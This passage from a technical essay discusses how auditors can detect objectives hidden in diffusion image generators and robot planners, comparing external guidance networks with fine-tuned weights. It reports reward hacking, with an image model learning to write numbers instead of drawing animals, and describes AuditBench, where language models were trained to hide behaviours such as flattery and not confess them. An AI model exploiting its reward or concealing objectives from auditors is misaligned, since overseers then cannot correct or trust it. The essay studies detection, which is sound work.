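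In a separate test whose prompts did name race and gender, optimising for PickScore increased the rate of sexualised images by 19% for female subjects and 7% for male subjects. The queries on matched images could not have predicted this, because those images didn't vary in how sexualised they were and the problem appeared only under optimisation.

The choice of test images can also change an audit's result. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in pictures of faces and scored them with the LAION aesthetics predictor. The predictor strongly favoured darker skin on AI-generated faces, with an asymmetry of −0.211, but weakly favoured lighter skin on real photographs, with an asymmetry of +0.032.

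Xu concludes that tests on synthetic images alone are misleading. But the result on generated faces may matter more to an auditor of an image generator, because generated faces are closer to what the scorer receives during sampling. For the same reason, an auditor of a robot planner should test $\mathcal{J}$ on the planner's own half-denoised plans as well as on recorded and handwritten ones.

Once an auditor finds a bias in an external scorer, someone can correct the scorer without retraining the generator. Mannering and colleagues added a term to each score that offsets the effect of predicted attractiveness. They fitted it on 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tested it on 9,000 others, where the correlation between attractiveness and one scorer's ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They scored finished pictures, so their test doesn't show whether the correction would still work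 if the corrected score were used to steer a sampler.

### Why the outputs may not follow the reward

Even when an auditor knows the reward and the base model, the outputs may not follow the exponential tilt exactly. Janner and colleagues state that sampling from this distribution exactly is intractable, and Diffuser uses a Gaussian approximation at each step. Uehara and colleagues describe a range of guidance methods that approximate the tilt in different ways.

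The error can be large even when the reward network has learned its task perfectly. Suppose 1% of a trajectory model's plans go left, and the reward adds 5 for going left. At $w=1$, the tilt would send 60% of plans left. Let $q$ be the chance that a half-denoised plan ends up going left. The correct guidance is the gradient of $\log(1-q+qe^5)$, but a network trained by ordinary regression to predict the reward, like $\mathcal{J}$, learns $5q$. At $q=0.01$, the correct function rises by about 60 per unit of $q$, and the regression network by only 5. If the sampler takes many small steps with fresh noise, and the starting noise says nothing about the route, the share of plans that go left is

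$$\frac{1-e^{-10\times 0.01}}{1-e^{-10}} \approx 0.095$$

The planner therefore goes left about 10% of the time instead of 60%. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) address this problem with a training loss that yields the correct guidance, given unlimited data and network capacity. They point out that earlier methods had no such guarantee.

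Classifier guidance has a similar weakness. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) generated single numbers from two narrow clusters at −1 and 1. They changed only the classifier, keeping the diffusion model and starting noise fixed. With a linear classifier at guidance scale $w=1$, many samples ended up in the wrong cluster. Larger scales pushed samples more strongly away from the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided between the two classes.

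The gradient problem that Xie and colleagues described also arises here. For example, two classifiers might estimate the probability that $x$ belongs to the right-hand cluster as $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $1/(1+e^{-10x})$. An auditor who compared only their labels would find no difference, because they assign the same label to every number, but the gradients of their log-probabilities at $x=0$ are 0.5 and 5.

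Zhao and Schwing attribute part of the mismatch they measured to classifier guidance's assumption that noise is added to a sample in the same way regardless of its class. Ordinary diffusion models satisfy this assumption by construction, so errors in the trained networks and the limited number of steps seem more likely causes. Whatever the cause, the auditor has to test the classifier's gradients on noisy samples.

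Jiao and colleagues prove that classifier-free guidance lowers the average of $1/p(c\mid x)$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that a sample belongs to the requested class. They describe the distribution that guidance samples from as an open question. An auditor can use their theorem to predict that this average will fall, but not how much variety the samples will lose.

### Steering from outside the guidance term

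An audit of the guidance term misses the trajectory model's own tendencies. Janner and colleagues used no guidance when the task was to build the tallest possible tower, and Diffuser still scored 58.7 out of 100. The model had learned from demonstrations to build towers, so an auditor would have found no reward for building them.

Janner and colleagues' maze planner also had no reward network. They fixed the first and last positions of each plan, and the model generated the rest. The objective was in the sampling code that overwrites the last position. The planner averaged 119.5 on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert.

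The same reward can also act in more than one place. The planner in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* uses the reward to guide denoising, then generates several plans and picks the one with the highest reward. It also forces plans to satisfy constraints. Setting $w=0$ in the denoising step would leave the selection step's preference for high-reward plans in place. Suppose the trajectory model goes left 60% of the time without guidance and the reward favours the left route. A planner that picks the best of four plans goes left whenever at least one of them does, which happens 97% of the time.

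Switching guidance off mid-run can also give a false result. Janner and colleagues save time by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising it again, instead of starting from pure noise. Part of a route chosen under guidance can therefore remain after the guidance is off, so an auditor should start the unguided test from pure noise.

Auditors of fine-tuned models have to make the same checks, because developers can use all these techniques with fine-tuned weights too. Keeping one objective outside the weights makes it easier to find, but doesn't rule out others.

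### Knowing the reward without foreseeing its exploitation

Black and colleagues knew exactly how the reward for their animal-counting model worked. A vision-language model called LLaVA described each picture, and another program compared the description with the prompt. The image model still learned to write numbers in its pictures instead of drawing the right number of animals. This is a *typographic attack*, which exploits a known weakness of vision models by using writing in a picture to change how they describe it.

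An auditor with the scorer could have confirmed the weakness quickly by adding the word "six" to a picture of eight turtles, but only after thinking of that test.

This failure comes from the reward, so guidance could produce it too. A sampler that generated many pictures and kept the one with the highest score would tend to keep pictures with the right word in them. Training probably makes exploitation more likely, because it can strengthen a rare trick over thousands of pictures. In Black and colleagues' comparison, training also raised the aesthetic score more than guidance did.

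Where the objective is stored matters more once developers have found the problem. With external guidance, they can correct the scorer or stop using it, and the next picture comes from an unchanged image model. A fine-tuned model keeps writing numbers in its pictures even after they correct the scorer, so they have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

An auditor can know which images a scorer rates highly and still be wrong about what optimising for its score will produce. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines the LAION aesthetics predictor. Across about 330,000 images in two art collections, the predictor rated realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits highest. Yet when Black and colleagues used the predictor as a training reward, their model turned realistic animals into artistic drawings. The findings are compatible because ranking existing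 artworks is different from searching for whatever raises an animal picture's score.

An auditor who has the scorer can still use it to help explain such side effects. When Black and colleagues trained for prompts like "a dolphin riding a bike", nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like or artistic. They suggest that the base model may associate such scenes with illustrations, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. An auditor could test the second explanation by scoring cartoons and photographs of the same scenes with it. An auditor who had only the fine-tuned weights would see the cartoons but could not tell which explanation was right.

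A second scorer can also help detect exploitation. Black and colleagues trained a model on ImageReward for four prompts and tracked the aesthetics predictor's scores for its pictures. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries, which they took as a sign of over-optimisation.

### A robot with a hidden preference for one route

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door through a left or a right corridor of equal length. Its trajectory model learned from recordings in which 60% of trips went left, and someone has added a hidden bonus of 1 for going left. Under the exact tilt at $w=1$, the odds of going left rise from 1.5 to $1.5\times e \approx 4.1$, so the robot goes left 80% of the time. A reward network trained by regression would give 81%, so the approximation makes little difference for a bonus this small.

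If the bonus is in the guidance network, an auditor with the complete planner can score two mirror-image plans and find that the left one scores 1 higher. The planner goes left 60% of the time without guidance and 80% with it, so the auditor can tell the habit it learned from the recordings apart from the preference the reward added. Subtracting 1 from the score of every plan that goes left removes the bonus without changing the rest of the reward.

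An auditor who has the guidance network but not the trajectory model can find the bonus but can't predict the robot's behaviour. If the trajectory model went left in 10% of its plans, the bonus for going left would raise this to 23%, so the robot would still usually go right.

Suppose the developers instead fine-tune the trajectory model on the same reward, with a KL coefficient of 1, and discard the reward network. The robot still goes left 80% of the time. An auditor with both the original and fine-tuned models can generate 1,000 plans from each and compare the log-odds of going left, which are about 0.4 for the original and 1.4 for the fine-tuned model. The difference of 1.0, with a margin of error of about 0.2, estimates the bonus divided by the KL coefficient. The auditor could also fit a relative reward and query it in place of $\mathcal{J}$, but recovering a reward introduces errors.

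Without the base model, the auditor sees only that the robot goes left 80% of the time. The recordings might have had the same proportion, with no bonus, or the base model might have used both corridors equally, with a bonus of 1.4.

| What the auditor has | Share of plans going left | Added preference for the left | Removing the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance network and trajectory model | 60% without guidance, 80% with it | 1, read from the network | Correct the reward or switch it off |
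| Guidance network alone | Unknown | 1, read from the network | Correct the reward; effect on behaviour unknown |
| Fine-tuned and base models | 60% before fine-tuning, 80% after | About 1, if the KL coefficient is known | Go back to the base model, or weaken everything that fine-tuning added |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 80% | Unknown | Train further |

The comparison assumes that the auditor thought to check the routes. If the bonus applied only when the robot carried one type of parcel, an auditor with $\mathcal{J}$ could quickly score pairs of plans for every type. An auditor with the two trajectory models would have to use both models to generate plans for each type. Neither auditor could tell from the networks whether someone intended the bonus. $\mathcal{J}$ might have learned it from recordings in which trips through the left corridor happened to earn more reward.

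### Designing a blind test

In a blind test, auditors don't know which objective the experimenters have hidden. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI agent questioned each model without knowing which behaviour it had and submitted ten guesses. Another model then judged whether any guess was correct.

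The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue. Some tools that exposed useful evidence on their own did little to help the agent, so an experimenter has to test the whole audit as well as its parts. Models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it.

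Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would report one in a normal model. A test for diffusion models should include some with no hidden behaviour.

The closest diffusion experiments look for people, characters and similar content in models that users have fine-tuned and shared. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared each fine-tuned model's errors with its base model's on noisy images of a given concept, using the late stages of denoising, where the prompt has less influence. Their method was over 90% accurate both on 320 models they had trained and on 690 from a public sharing site. The auditor knew which concept to look for and had example pictures, so the test wasn't blind. Qiu and colleagues' search for undisclosed concepts in adapters is closer to a blind test because it starts without the concept's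 name, but it also looks for concepts rather than rewards.

The robot example could be turned into a fair comparison. Experimenters would build two systems from the same trajectory model, adding a preference for going left through a guidance network in one and through fine-tuning in the other. They would adjust both until the robots went left equally often, so that neither preference was easier to notice from behaviour. Other pairs of systems would have different preferences, including some that apply only in rare situations. The experimenters should also use several training methods, because reward fine-tuning and distillation may leave different traces.

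All auditors would have the same time and computing budget, but only some would get the base model. Naming the objective should count for only part of the score. Auditors should also predict which route the robot will take in new buildings, then remove the preference without making the robot worse at reaching the door.

Auditors of the guided planners should receive the full sampling code and the trajectory model. In some of those planners, the experimenters should put the preference in the trajectory model and not in the guidance network, so that an auditor who checked only the guidance network would wrongly approve the planner.
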